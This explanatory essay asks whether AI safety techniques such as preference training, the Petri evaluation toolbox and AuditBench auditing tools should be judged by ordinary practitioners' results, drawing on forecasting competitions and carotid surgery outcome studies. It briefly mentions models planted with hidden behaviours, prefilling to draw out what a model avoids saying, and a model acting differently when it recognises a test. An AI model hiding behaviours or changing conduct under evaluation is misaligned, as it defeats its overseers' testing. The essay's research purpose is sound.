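# Should AI safety techniques be judged by their results in average practitioners' hands?

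## What the question asks

AI safety techniques are procedures for getting an AI system to behave as people intend, or for checking whether it does. Researchers at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes invent them, and usually run the first tests themselves. They choose the model and the test cases, adjust the method until it works, and learn from months of failed attempts which steps are easy to get wrong. The results they publish therefore show how well the technique worked when its inventors used it.

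The protection a safety technique provides depends on how well it works for the people who adopt it. Suppose a bank trains a customer-service model with a published method. Its customers will deal with the model that the bank's own engineers produced after reading the paper, choosing their settings and meeting a deadline. Those engineers may do as well as the inventors did or much worse, and readers can't tell which from the paper, since a single team produced all its numbers. Checks by outsiders would help, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, lists the near-absence of organised independent verification among five gaps in research on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with keeping a system's aims and conduct compatible with human values.

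Whether AI safety techniques should be judged by how well they work for average practitioners depends a lot on the techniques and practitioners in question.

### Three kinds of technique

Training methods change the model itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference training, in which a language model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. The sample pair in OpenAI's customer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, answers a question about how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer mentions the morning clouds and gives the expected high and low, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The customer writes many such pairs and can also set beta, a hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training starts) that ranges from 0 to 2, or leave it on automatic. A high beta keeps the new model close to its old behaviour,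 and a low one lets the new preferences change it more. Two customers can therefore follow the same method and end up with quite different models. OpenAI is winding this service down and has closed it to new users, but the method is public and people can run it elsewhere.

Evaluations measure how a model behaves. Petri, a toolbox that the AI company Anthropic built and released in October 2025, uses one language model, the "auditor", to simulate situations for the model under test. A second, the "judge", then reads the transcripts and scores them for conduct such as deception. Anthropic has run Petri on each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic later passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator, as Mitchell reported in May 2026 in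 *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Users have to choose how to set Petri up. Its third version lets them alter the auditor separately from the model under test, and an add-on lets them run the tests inside the model's real scaffold, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

Auditing tools help an investigator look for a problem that nobody has yet identified. With a tool called prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues it, which can draw out things it would otherwise avoid saying. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare prefilling with other tools, some of which read the model's internal activity, on 56 language models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. Someone has to interpret what an auditing tool produces, whereas an evaluation like Petri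 produces a score, so one might expect the results of auditing to depend more on who does it. An evaluation can also serve as an auditing tool, as when Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator a stock of Petri transcripts to search.

### Operators and average practitioners

An operator is the person, team or AI agent that applies a technique. The word is already used in the regulation of medical tests. Some American laboratories are certified to run only simple tests with little risk of a wrong result. *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020), guidance from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, asks manufacturers who want to supply these laboratories for studies showing that the risk of error is insignificant "in the hands of the intended user", whom it calls the operator. Companion FDA guidance distinguishes trained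 operators, who often run the studies for a device's ordinary clearance, from untrained operators, who have little or no training or practice in laboratory testing and should run the studies for the CLIA waiver. The same device can therefore have separate results for trained and untrained operators.

The operator of an AI safety technique can be an AI agent. In AuditBench, the investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents do alignment training, and 28 people attempt the work for comparison.

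An average practitioner is a typical member of the group that will actually apply a technique, as opposed to its inventors or leading experts. The term has no definite meaning until someone names that group. For a service that offers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data), the group might be every engineer with an account. For a method that only makes sense during the first training of a very large model, it is a few specialist teams, whose average member most people would call an expert. The 28 participants just mentioned are harder to classify. Each had at least a year of technical AI safety experience and a paper on the relevant kind of failure, which puts them well above the ordinary engineer, but according to the study's discussion, researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

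Economists have faced the same choice in designing social experiments. *Will It Scale?*, a 2024 essay by Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a preschool that List and colleagues started near Chicago to test a curriculum. They hired the sort of people who would normally take a job in such a district, including a few outstanding teachers, instead of following the usual practice of recruiting outstanding teachers. They reasoned that not every teacher could be outstanding across thousands of schools.

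### Efficacy, effectiveness and sensitivity to the operator

Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, which is how well a technique works under the favourable conditions of its original tests, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. In *Tempering implementation optimism*, Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025) express the two as the questions "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" In their example, an efficacy trial of a drug might give it in a hospital, in precise doses and under professional oversight, while an effectiveness trial would follow patients who have other illnesses and the usual amount of supervision. Most studies fall somewhere between the two. Researchers can place a trial on this scale with PRECIS-2, a tool that rates nine aspects of the trial, such as who takes part and how strictly staff must follow the instructions.

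Operator sensitivity is a narrower concept that describes how much a technique's results change with who applies it. A technique can work much worse in ordinary use than in the laboratory and still have low operator sensitivity, if ordinary cases are harder and every operator's results fall by about the same amount. It can also have high operator sensitivity and no average loss, if some later users do better than the inventors and others do worse.

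People choosing between methods mainly need to know about method-operator interaction, where changing the operator changes one method's results more than another's. As a hypothetical example, suppose three auditing methods find the following numbers of hidden flaws out of 100.

| Method | Expert operator | Average practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 50 |

A and B each find ten fewer flaws when an average practitioner uses them instead of an expert. B is better than A for both groups, so a comparison run entirely by experts would have given the right advice. C is as good as B for experts, but it finds thirty fewer flaws for average practitioners, which makes it worse than A for them. If experts carry out a share *p* of all audits, A finds 60 + 10*p* flaws on average and C finds 50 + 30*p*, so C finds more than A only when *p* is above one half.

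*Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* (Corrigan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the same situation with two hypothetical operations. Procedure B is worse than Procedure A when a novice performs it and better when an expert does. Trials of the same two procedures will therefore favour A if most of the surgeons are inexperienced and B if most are experienced, and may find no difference if their experience falls in between. Surgeons also gain experience over time, so an average that was right during the trial can be wrong by the time hospitals act on it.

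An interaction does not have to reverse the ranking. If C had fallen only to 65, it would still have beaten A. But the ranking can't reverse without an interaction, so knowing only that ordinary users are less skilled doesn't help anyone choose between methods. It can still help them decide whether to rely on any of the methods. A company that requires 75 flaws in 100 to be found would accept B when an expert uses it but not when an average practitioner does. Statisticians have models for estimating such interactions, and disputes about them are older than modern AI. One in 1979 was about whether complex forecasting methods had failed or only the people applying them.

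### Why later results might fall short

If a technique does worse for later users than it did for its inventors, there are at least five possible explanations.

1. The later operators have less skill. They misread the instructions, choose poor settings or miss a sign of trouble that an inventor would have caught.
2. They have less time or money. An engineer who can afford two training runs can't do much tuning, the trying out of different hyperparameters to find those that work best, however good she is at it.
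3. Their cases are harder. Efficacy trials in medicine often select motivated patients with few complications, as Nilsen and colleagues note, and the inventors of an auditing tool may likewise have tried it on models whose flaws were easy to expose.
4. The setting has changed, so that the technique now operates among different software, users and rules.
5. The first result was partly luck, and people published it because it looked good.

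Only the first is strictly about the operator's skill. To see how much of a drop it explains, one can imagine the inventors working in the later operator's place, with the same budget, cases and surroundings. Any part of the drop that would disappear is due to skill, and the rest has other causes.

The changed setting deserves a closer look, because it takes a particular form in AI. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. S is the scaffold, and C is the context: who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees them. They imagine one model in two medical advice systems. The first passes each question straight to the model. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history,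 current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A question about a drug interaction will get different treatment in the two systems, and the weights are identical. A training method acts on M. Its results in use can therefore shift because of S and C even if every engineer involved is as able as the inventors. (If the engineers built the scaffold, and built it badly, that part does belong under skill.)

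Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) explain in *The Science of Using Science* why luck inflates the results that people act on, even though it can raise or lower the result of any single study. Each team's error averages out to zero, but attention goes to the programme with the largest measured effect, which was probably lucky. Economists call this pattern the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the lot's value. The bias grows with the number of competing teams. If two teams test two equally good methods, and their errors follow a normal curve with the same spread, the better-looking result will overstate the truth by a little over half a standard error on average. With ten teams, the figure is about one and a half standard errors. Al-Ubaydli and List point out in their essay that a single team can produce the same bias by rerunning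 an experiment until it gets lucky and presenting that run as the only attempt.

When a technique produces worse results in other people's hands, the results alone don't show why. Criminologists have debated a similar problem: why trials of crime-prevention programmes might report larger effects when the programme's developers take part than when independent researchers work alone. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that a conflict of interest might be biasing the developers' studies, which he called the "cynical view". On the rival "high fidelity view", developers make sure staff deliver the programme properly, so the difference would be a real effect of who runs it. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied that developers may be drawn to places where they can already tell that the local partners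 are competent, or that independent evaluators may be biased against finding success. They also doubted that one can always tell a developer from an evaluator, since they had considered themselves both at different times during a series of twelve trials of meetings between offenders and victims.

AI research adds the difficulty that companies don't always publish their methods in full. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set out to test a method that continues a model's early training on documents about how it ought to behave. They built their version from the best public understanding of the method and cautioned that it may not match what the leading companies do. If outsiders working from public information get weaker results than a company reports, the reason may be that they ran a different method, not that they were less skilled.

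### Whether results drop, and whose results should count

Evidence can, at least in principle, answer the factual questions of whether results drop, by how much and for which of the five reasons, and the answers may well differ between techniques. Whose results should count is a normative question about what standard to hold a technique to.

Corrigan and colleagues describe two designs for surgical trials that measure different things. An experts-only trial admits surgeons who have finished learning both operations, and it compares the operations as experts perform them. A "pragmatic" trial admits the range of surgeons who would operate in practice, and it compares the operations' average results across that range. Two flawless trials, one of each design, can therefore correctly favor different operations. More data would make each result more precise, but which one a hospital should act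 on would still depend on who will be operating there and whether the hospital can restrict the operation to its experts.

The choice of standard matters more when a technique's results vary more between practitioners, and it makes no difference if everyone gets the same results. But a gap in results doesn't show which standard is right. Someone who learns that a method does much worse for average practitioners might conclude that the method is poor, that the practitioners need training, or that only experts should use it.

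## The forecasting competitions: do simple methods need less skill?

The forecasting dispute of 1979 was about Box-Jenkins, a procedure that academic forecasters generally considered the most accurate way to extend a series of past figures, such as a firm's monthly sales, into the future. Two researchers tried it on 111 series and found that much simpler methods did at least as well. A critic suspected that the researchers weren't very good at Box-Jenkins. If he was right, Box-Jenkins might still be the best method for experts while simple methods were better for everyone else. That would be a method-operator interaction strong enough to reverse the ranking.

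### How exponential smoothing and Box-Jenkins work

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new figure:

Lₜ = αXₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁

Xₜ is the new figure, Lₜ₋₁ is the old estimate, and Lₜ is the updated estimate, which is the forecast for the next period. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a shop's estimate is 100 sales a month, α is 0.5, and the next three months bring 110, 103 and 120 sales.

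1. 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105
2. 0.5 × 103 + 0.5 × 105 = 104
3. 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 104 = 112

The forecast for the fourth month is 112. The latest figure gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter and the one before that an eighth, so old figures gradually stop mattering. A computer can try many values of α and keep the one that would have given the smallest squared errors on past data, so nobody has to choose it by eye. Holt's version of the method also tracks a trend, and the Holt-Winters version adds a seasonal pattern. According to *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020), Robert Brown developed exponential smoothing to predict demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses, and it had to be simple enough for the mechanical calculators of the time.

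George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out their procedure in a book in 1970. The analyst picks a model from a large family, called ARMA, in which each figure depends on *p* earlier figures and *q* earlier random errors. With *p* and *q* both at 1, the model is

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ − θeₜ₋₁

where eₜ is the new random error and φ and θ are constants. Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, go through the steps and note where an analyst's judgement comes in.

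1. Make the series stationary, meaning that its average and its spread don't drift over time. The analyst may replace the figures with the changes between them, which is called differencing, or take logarithms. Even academic experts can make mistakes with such transformations.
2. Choose *p* and *q*. The analyst looks at how strongly the figures correlate with those one, two or more periods earlier, and looks for a model that would produce that pattern. Several models often fit, and the analyst can't tell which will forecast best. With seasonal series there is hardly ever enough data to settle the seasonal part of the model, so users proceed by trial and error.
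3. Estimate the constants. A computer does this without help.
4. Check that the errors left over look random. If they don't, go back and choose another model.

Exponential smoothing is one of the models that an analyst can end up with. After differencing, and with φ at zero, the forecast for the next change is −θeₜ. Since eₜ is the gap between the latest figure and the forecast for it, Xₜ − Lₜ₋₁, the forecast for the next figure is

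Xₜ − θ(Xₜ − Lₜ₋₁) = (1 − θ)Xₜ + θLₜ₋₁

which is exponential smoothing with α = 1 − θ. An analyst who always found the right model should therefore do at least as well as someone who smooths everything, provided that the future resembles the past. So when Box-Jenkins lost to smoothing, it was natural to suspect the analyst.

### "The skill of the analyst"

The early comparisons disagreed. In *Empirical Comparison of Models for Short Range Forecasting* (1973), Groff tested ten Box-Jenkins models on 63 monthly sales series and found that the best ones had errors about equal to or larger than those of exponential smoothing. In 1974, Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series and reported that Box-Jenkins was more accurate. When they presented the work to the Royal Statistical Society, Jenkins told the meeting that "model building is best done by the human brain". Hyndman quotes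 this remark as typical of the time in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*.

Newbold and Granger had compared a human analyst using Box-Jenkins with an automatic version of Holt-Winters. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, pointed out that an analyst can use judgement with Holt-Winters too, for example in choosing how to model the seasons, and he reanalysed seven of the series on which Box-Jenkins had looked much better. The original comparison therefore hadn't tested whether the simple method would also do better in skilled hands.

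A year later Makridakis and Hibon (1979) published their results on 111 series in *Accuracy of Forecasting*. One person had run all the methods, and the simple ones did as well as Box-Jenkins or better. Chatfield now raised the objection himself, saying he found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, "if properly applied", could be worse than so many simple methods. He suspected that when studies disagreed, the reason was "the skill of the analyst", and added that Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures. According to Hyndman, they replied that Chatfield might read some psychology and learn about biases.

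*The Accuracy of Alternative Extrapolation Models* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) later collected commentaries from several sides of the dispute. In his commentary, Makridakis recalled that before the 1979 study he too had thought Box-Jenkins the most accurate technique available, which makes it less likely that he was out to discredit it. He also complained that its defenders always blamed poor results on the person using it. After Chatfield himself co-wrote a Box-Jenkins case study in 1973, critics accused him and his co-author of using the method improperly. After a 1978 competition on just four series, critics again blamed the person who ran Box-Jenkins.

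Makridakis had a point, because if every poor result is blamed on the analyst, no result can count against the method. But Chatfield could still have been right about the 1979 results. A fair way to check is to decide who counts as an expert before anyone sees the results.

### Experts run the methods

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports a contest that forecasters call the M-Competition, which compared 24 methods on 1001 series about firms, industries, national economies and populations. The forecasts ran up to 18 months ahead for monthly series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and six years for yearly ones.

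Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney ran Box-Jenkins. He needed more than an hour per series on average, and the full set would have taken him about six months of full-time work, so he did only every ninth series, 111 in all. Bayesian forecasting took about five minutes of someone's time to choose a model and start the program. All the other methods ran automatically, so anyone who put the same series through the same program would get the same forecasts. In that narrow sense, an automatic method has no operator sensitivity, because its inventor has already made the choices and written them into the program.

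The competition included no average practitioners, so it measured how the methods performed for experts. Some of the experts, such as Rudolf Lewandowski and Emanuel Parzen, were running methods they had invented. Makridakis and colleagues count seven experts in the 1982 paper and mention no open call, though Makridakis recalled a year later that there had been eight participants. Hyndman writes that anyone could submit forecasts, but the paper is the better evidence because the participants wrote it.

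Even so, the sophisticated methods weren't more accurate overall. Makridakis and Hibon's 1997 paper compares methods by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a percentage of the true figure. By that measure, exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data beat Box-Jenkins overall and at most distances into the future. Box-Jenkins also lost, by a smaller margin, to a forecast that repeats the latest figure, adjusted for the season.

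Robert Carbone, another participant, reported in his reply in Armstrong and Lusk's collection that, for forecasts one period ahead, Box-Jenkins had an average error of 10.3% and his own automatic method 9.8%. He and Andersen then repeated the comparison from many starting dates, with 1528 forecasts for each method, and found errors of 9.8% for Box-Jenkins and 10.2% for the automatic method. The extra hour per series made no reliable difference, though Makridakis noted that the sophisticated methods did better at three or four periods ahead than at one.

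There were exceptions. Sophisticated methods did best on national economic figures, where Parzen's method had an average error of 11.2%, compared with 18.4% on figures from firms and their divisions. The choice of measure also mattered. Andersen recalculated the short-term results with a measure that Newbold and Granger had used in 1974 and found, as they had, that Box-Jenkins was slightly ahead.

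The 1982 paper contained about 17,000 numbers and little interpretation. According to Makridakis, participants objected to his interpretations and asked for more tables in which their own methods did well. Commentators were left to interpret the results in 1983, and three of them directly discussed the person applying the method.

Michael Geurts of Brigham Young University still thought the analyst might partly explain the conflict with Newbold and Granger's 1974 study. He wrote that exponential smoothing is mechanical, whereas Box-Jenkins takes insight and experience, and that two experienced forecasters who look at the same correlations will probably choose different models. He admitted that one could say this about any competition. He also suggested that Newbold and Granger might have used an inferior version of smoothing, or that their series might have happened to suit Box-Jenkins. Nobody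 could check, since Makridakis had been unable to get their data.

Newbold objected that the contest had stopped people from thinking. Sensible forecasters plot the data, look for odd values and use what they know about the business, but nobody had done this for 22 of the 24 methods. He wanted detailed case studies instead. Robert Fildes, who had run the Bayesian method, answered that a company may have to forecast thousands of products every week and can't give each one individual attention. They seem to have had different practitioners in mind. An analyst with a week to work on one important series may well benefit from Box-Jenkins in ways that a stock controller with 1,000 products can't.

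Everette Gardner, who managed information systems for the US Atlantic Fleet, recommended Holt or Holt-Winters for most series when the application had to be simple. If a specialist was available, he thought several sophisticated methods were worth considering, including Parzen's and Lewandowski's. He saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere in the results, so he did not defend it as the expert's choice.

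The choice of series may have made skill look less valuable than it is. Another commentator, Robert McLaughlin, compared 15 methods on 68 monthly series and found that only six methods beat a no-change forecast once he had allowed for the seasons. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* (1983) similarly suggests that many of the series were uninformative, and that if they are typical, extrapolation will often fail whichever method people use. An expert can find little in such a series that a beginner would miss. The gap between them could be larger on data with more structure.

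### Experts against people with limited training

The M-Competition compared methods but couldn't measure the value of expertise, because only experts took part. Measuring that requires people with different amounts of training to use the same methods on the same data. Carbone, Andersen and colleagues did this in *Comparing for Different Time Series Methods the Value of Technical Expertise* (1983). Experts and people with limited training forecast 25 series with Box-Jenkins, Holt-Winters and the Carbone-Longini filter, which adjusts the weights in its model as new figures arrive.

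The experiment also tested whether analysing each series individually or adjusting the forecasts by judgement improved accuracy. Neither these nor technical expertise helped much compared with running the methods as black boxes. People with limited training made significantly more accurate forecasts with the simpler methods than with Box-Jenkins.

Carbone had a stake in the result because he had co-invented the Carbone-Longini filter, and he might have liked to find that automatic methods need no expert. But Andersen was the Box-Jenkins analyst from the M-Competition, and neither of them had invented Holt-Winters. Carbone's conflict of interest is a reason to want other people to replicate the finding, but only a weak reason to think it wrong.

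How widely the finding applies depends on what "limited training" meant. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, describes the participants as students who, after modest instruction, did as well as experts with Box-Jenkins and other methods. He concluded that expertise matters little once a user has reached a certain, apparently modest, level. Carbone made a broader claim in his 1983 reply by calling them "typical users". Students who have just learned a method may remember its steps better than a company's forecaster does, but know less about the business. The experiment also provides no evidence about how people below Armstrong's modest level would do.

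A significant gap between Box-Jenkins and the simpler methods among beginners doesn't establish on its own that lack of skill hurts Box-Jenkins more. To show this method-operator interaction, the researchers would have to show that the gap was wider for beginners than for experts. If experts got little more out of Box-Jenkins than beginners did, lack of skill can't explain much of the beginners' poor results with it.

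Twenty-five series is also a small sample for detecting an interaction. If the difference between the beginners' gap and the experts' gap varied from series to series with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average difference over 25 series would have a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points. A real interaction of one or two points could easily go undetected, even though differences of that size can decide which method a company should buy.

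### What the studies support

Concluding from simple methods' wins that they need less skill confuses three different claims, and some have better evidence than others.

The best-supported claim is that simple methods are about as accurate as complex ones, even when experts do the forecasting. The M-Competition tested this, and other studies mostly found the same. Armstrong found 39 published comparisons of simple and sophisticated extrapolation. The difference was negligible in 21, while the sophisticated method did better in 11 and the simple one in seven. Later work had challenged three of the 11, and in another three the "sophisticated" method was exponential smoothing. Without those six, the sophisticated method did better in five and the simple one in seven. Armstrong rated the methods' sophistication himself and warned that others might rate them differently. Still, a large advantage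 for complex methods would probably have shown up in these comparisons.

The claim that expertise adds little to any of the methods rests mainly on one experiment, by Carbone and colleagues, with people who had some training. Automatic versions of Box-Jenkins did about as well as Andersen had, but this supports the claim only indirectly, because it shows that a program can replace the expert, not that a beginner working by hand can.

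None of these studies shows that complex methods lose more accuracy than simple ones when unskilled people use them. That claim would matter most to someone choosing a method for average practitioners, and it may well be true, since Box-Jenkins gives its user more chances to make mistakes. But the one experiment that could have shown it found that expertise had little effect. Simple methods were a reasonable choice for average forecasters in 1983 because they were cheaper and about as accurate as complex ones, whoever used them.

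### When software makes the analyst's choices

Automatic Box-Jenkins programs also let researchers find out what had gone wrong with the method. In their 1997 paper, Makridakis and Hibon first checked that one such program was about as accurate as Andersen had been on his 111 series. They then ran it on all 1001 series, changing one step at a time. Seasonal adjustment beforehand and logarithms each helped slightly. The main problem was differencing, the standard way of removing a trend in step 1, because it led to forecasts in which trends continued more steadily than real trends usually do. When they let the trend fade out instead, accuracy improved consistently, and ARMA models became slightly more accurate than the corresponding simple methods.

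The weakness was therefore in the instructions, since an analyst who followed them perfectly would have had the same problem. Blaming the analyst had for years drawn attention away from a fixable step.

Later competitions favored simple methods less. The M3 competition, whose results came out in 2000, had 3003 series, and two entries stood out. One, the Theta method, looked complicated, but Hyndman and a colleague later showed that it was close to exponential smoothing with a trend added. The other was ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA (ARMA models with differencing). ForecastPro is complex inside, but it automates the choices that Andersen had spent an hour on.

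In their 2020 review, Makridakis and colleagues ran old and new methods on the data from three competitions. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's error by the error of a naive forecast on the series' past data. Lower is better.

| Method | 1982 data | M3 data | M4 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, after seasonal adjustment | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, after seasonal adjustment | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
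| Automatic ARIMA | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Average of automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| FFORMA | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Automatic ARIMA, a descendant of Box-Jenkins, now beats simple exponential smoothing on all three sets, including the 1982 series. But by the older measure, mean absolute percentage error, simple smoothing is still ahead on the 1982 data, at 17.0% against 18.9%, and the two tie on the M4 data. FFORMA, which came second in the M4 competition, uses machine learning to combine the forecasts of several methods. It beats both automatic ARIMA and simple smoothing on all three sets by either measure.

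Complex methods did not always forecast well in M4, which had 100,000 series. Most of the pure machine-learning entries did worse than the no-change forecast in the table's first row. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the series were too short for methods with so many parameters, and note that machine learning had done well on large collections of similar series, such as Amazon's product sales. In the M5 competition of 2020, which used Walmart's sales of thousands of related products, machine-learning methods took the top places.

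These results separate a method's complexity from the skill it requires, which went together in the 1970s. Box-Jenkins by hand was complex and took a skilled user. Automatic ARIMA uses the same family of models, but someone who has never looked at a correlation plot can run it and get the same forecast as a professor. When other techniques leave many choices to the operator, software might be able to make them, as automatic tuning may do for some ways of training AI models. The competitions still can't show how much skill the new methods take outside a contest, where someone has to clean the data, choose the program and notice when its forecasts are absurd.

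### Where forecasting differs from AI safety

Forecasters could settle so much because forecasts are easy to check. Competition organisers hold back the latest figures in each series and score every entry against them. A company that forecasts next month's sales finds out next month how wrong it was, so even an unskilled user can discover that a method is failing and switch. Easy scoring also helped researchers automate forecasting, since they could test each new program on thousands of series before anyone relied on it.

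Many AI safety techniques have no such answer key. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be fine, or the auditor may have missed a problem. This is why AuditBench uses models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours. An engineer who trains a model badly may not find out until the model meets a situation that nobody tested. A less skilled operator could therefore get poor results for a long time without knowing it, and researchers would find it harder to write software that makes good choices on the operator's behalf.

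The competitions also judged methods mostly by their typical errors. Gardner argued in Armstrong and Lusk's collection that avoiding large errors is often more important, because a factory that badly overestimates or underestimates demand can't change its capacity in time. For this purpose he preferred the mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Bayesian forecasting ranked first on that measure despite mediocre results on the others. An AI safety technique may mainly have to prevent rare, severe failures, and average accuracy over 1001 series is a poor guide to whether beginners and experts are equally good at avoiding them.

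Finally, the figures in a forecasting competition stay the same whoever forecasts them. Outside competitions, a forecast can change the outcome. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of a central bank that forecasts house prices and raises interest rates in response, so prices end up lower. A language model can react much more directly. It may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a clumsy test is easier to recognise. An inexperienced evaluator could then score every response correctly and still get the wrong answer, because the test had changed how the model behaved.

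## Carotid surgery and government nudges: results outside the original trials

In the forecasting experiment that compared experts with beginners, both groups worked on the same 25 series, so any gap in their results would have come from the people. Researchers can rarely arrange such a comparison once a method has spread. They usually have to compare the original trials with records of later results, when the operators, the cases and the setting had all changed.

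American patients were more than twice as likely to die after carotid surgery outside the large trials as inside them, and nudges run by government teams had about a sixth of the effect that academic journals reported. Lower skill among practitioners probably explains part of the higher death rate, but there is little sign that it explains any of the nudges' smaller effect.

### Deaths after carotid endarterectomy

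The carotid arteries run up either side of the neck and carry blood to the brain. Fatty deposits can narrow them, and a piece that breaks off can cause a stroke. In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens the artery and removes the deposit. The operation can itself cause a stroke or kill the patient, so the patient accepts a risk now in exchange for a lower risk over the following years. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the surgeon's complication rate. For someone without symptoms, whose risk of stroke is already low with drugs alone, an extra percentage point or two of complications can cancel the benefit.

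Two North American trials, NASCET for patients with symptoms and ACAS for patients without, showed that carotid surgery can prevent strokes. Hospitals had to demonstrate excellence to take part. Organisers of carotid trials may also check each surgeon's record, for instance by asking for their last 50 operations and admitting only surgeons with a rate of stroke and death below 3%. Within 30 days of surgery, 0.6% of patients died in NASCET and 0.1% in ACAS.

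Wennberg and colleagues (1998) counted deaths among 113,300 patients who had a carotid endarterectomy in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. They divided the hospitals outside the trials into three groups by how many of these operations each performed.

| Patients | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| In the ACAS trial | 0.1% |
| In the NASCET trial | 0.6% |
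| Medicare, at the 86 hospitals that took part in the trials | 1.4% |
| Medicare, at other hospitals with a high volume | 1.7% |
| Medicare, at other hospitals with an average volume | 1.9% |
| Medicare, at other hospitals with a low volume | 2.5% |

Among Medicare patients, mortality was 1.9 percentage points higher at low-volume hospitals than in NASCET. Even at the trial hospitals, which were supposed to be excellent, it was 0.8 points higher. A difference in patients is a more likely reason for this than a difference in surgical skill. The trials took selected patients, while Medicare's were mostly elderly and included people a trial would have turned away. The trial surgeons were presumably just as skilled outside the trial, although unvetted colleagues may have done some of the operations.

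Skill is a better candidate for explaining the other 1.1 points, the gap between the trial hospitals and the low-volume ones. After adjusting for other differences, Wennberg and colleagues estimated that patients at trial hospitals had a 43% lower risk of death than patients at low-volume hospitals. The unadjusted death rate was 44% lower (1.4% against 2.5%), so the differences between patients that Medicare's records capture explain very little of this gap. But the records may miss a lot, such as frailty. A hospital's volume is also only a rough guide to its surgeons' skill, because busy hospitals may also have better nurses and intensive care, and good surgeons attract more patients in the first place.

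*Surgeon case volume and 30-day mortality after carotid endarterectomy* (2015) covers 454,717 Medicare operations between 2001 and 2008. Patients were more likely to die if their surgeon had done fewer than ten endarterectomies in the past year, even after adjustment for other patient and surgeon characteristics. But practice can't be the only factor, because mortality fell from 1.40% to 1.17% over the same years even though the typical surgeon's annual count fell from 27 to 21 and the patients got older and sicker. Mortality was still higher than in the trials.

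### Where ordinary surgeons matched the trials

Thomas Feasby of the University of Calgary and colleagues reviewed the records of 3,283 patients who had the operation in western Canada. They counted strokes as well as deaths, so their figures aren't comparable with Wennberg's. According to HealthDay's *Adverse Events After Carotid Surgery Similar to Trials*, they estimated that 4.9% of patients with symptoms and 4.1% of those without had a stroke or died within 30 days. These results were as good as the trials' or better for patients with symptoms, and slightly worse for those without. They concluded that ordinary practice can achieve the trials' results.

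They also found that about 45% of the hospitals had higher rates than the guidelines recommend. The average across hospitals can therefore match the trials even when many hospitals fall short, which matters to a patient who can only go to one. Chance may explain some of these high rates, though. Suppose the limit is 3%, and a hospital with a true rate of exactly 3% operates on 50 patients. It has about a 44% chance of recording two or more strokes or deaths, which would put it at 4% or above.

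### Carotid stents and the operator's experience

In stenting, an alternative to endarterectomy, the operator leaves the deposit in place and holds the artery open with a small mesh tube. In the transfemoral version, the operator inserts the tube at the groin and guides it through the arch of the aorta to the neck, which may knock debris loose. In the newer transcarotid version, the operator enters the carotid artery through a cut low in the neck and temporarily reverses the blood flow to carry debris away from the brain.

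Columbo, Martinez-Camblor and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention*, followed 10,519 Medicare patients who had a carotid stent between 2016 and 2019. Among those without symptoms, the risk of a stroke within three years was 9.2% after transfemoral stenting and 5.1% after transcarotid stenting. Stroke and death were more common than in many of the transfemoral trials, whose operators had to pass a rigorous evaluation and often did supervised procedures first. Medicare's standards for operators were less strict. Some of the excess over the trials may be an artefact, because Columbo and colleagues used insurance codes to identify strokes after discharge, and these codes can overcount strokes.

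They also point to earlier results in which transcarotid stenting had a low stroke risk for both new and experienced operators, while transfemoral results varied with experience. If this holds up, it is the kind of interaction between method and operator that the forecasters failed to demonstrate, and a hospital with mostly new operators has more reason to choose the transcarotid method than one with mostly experienced operators.

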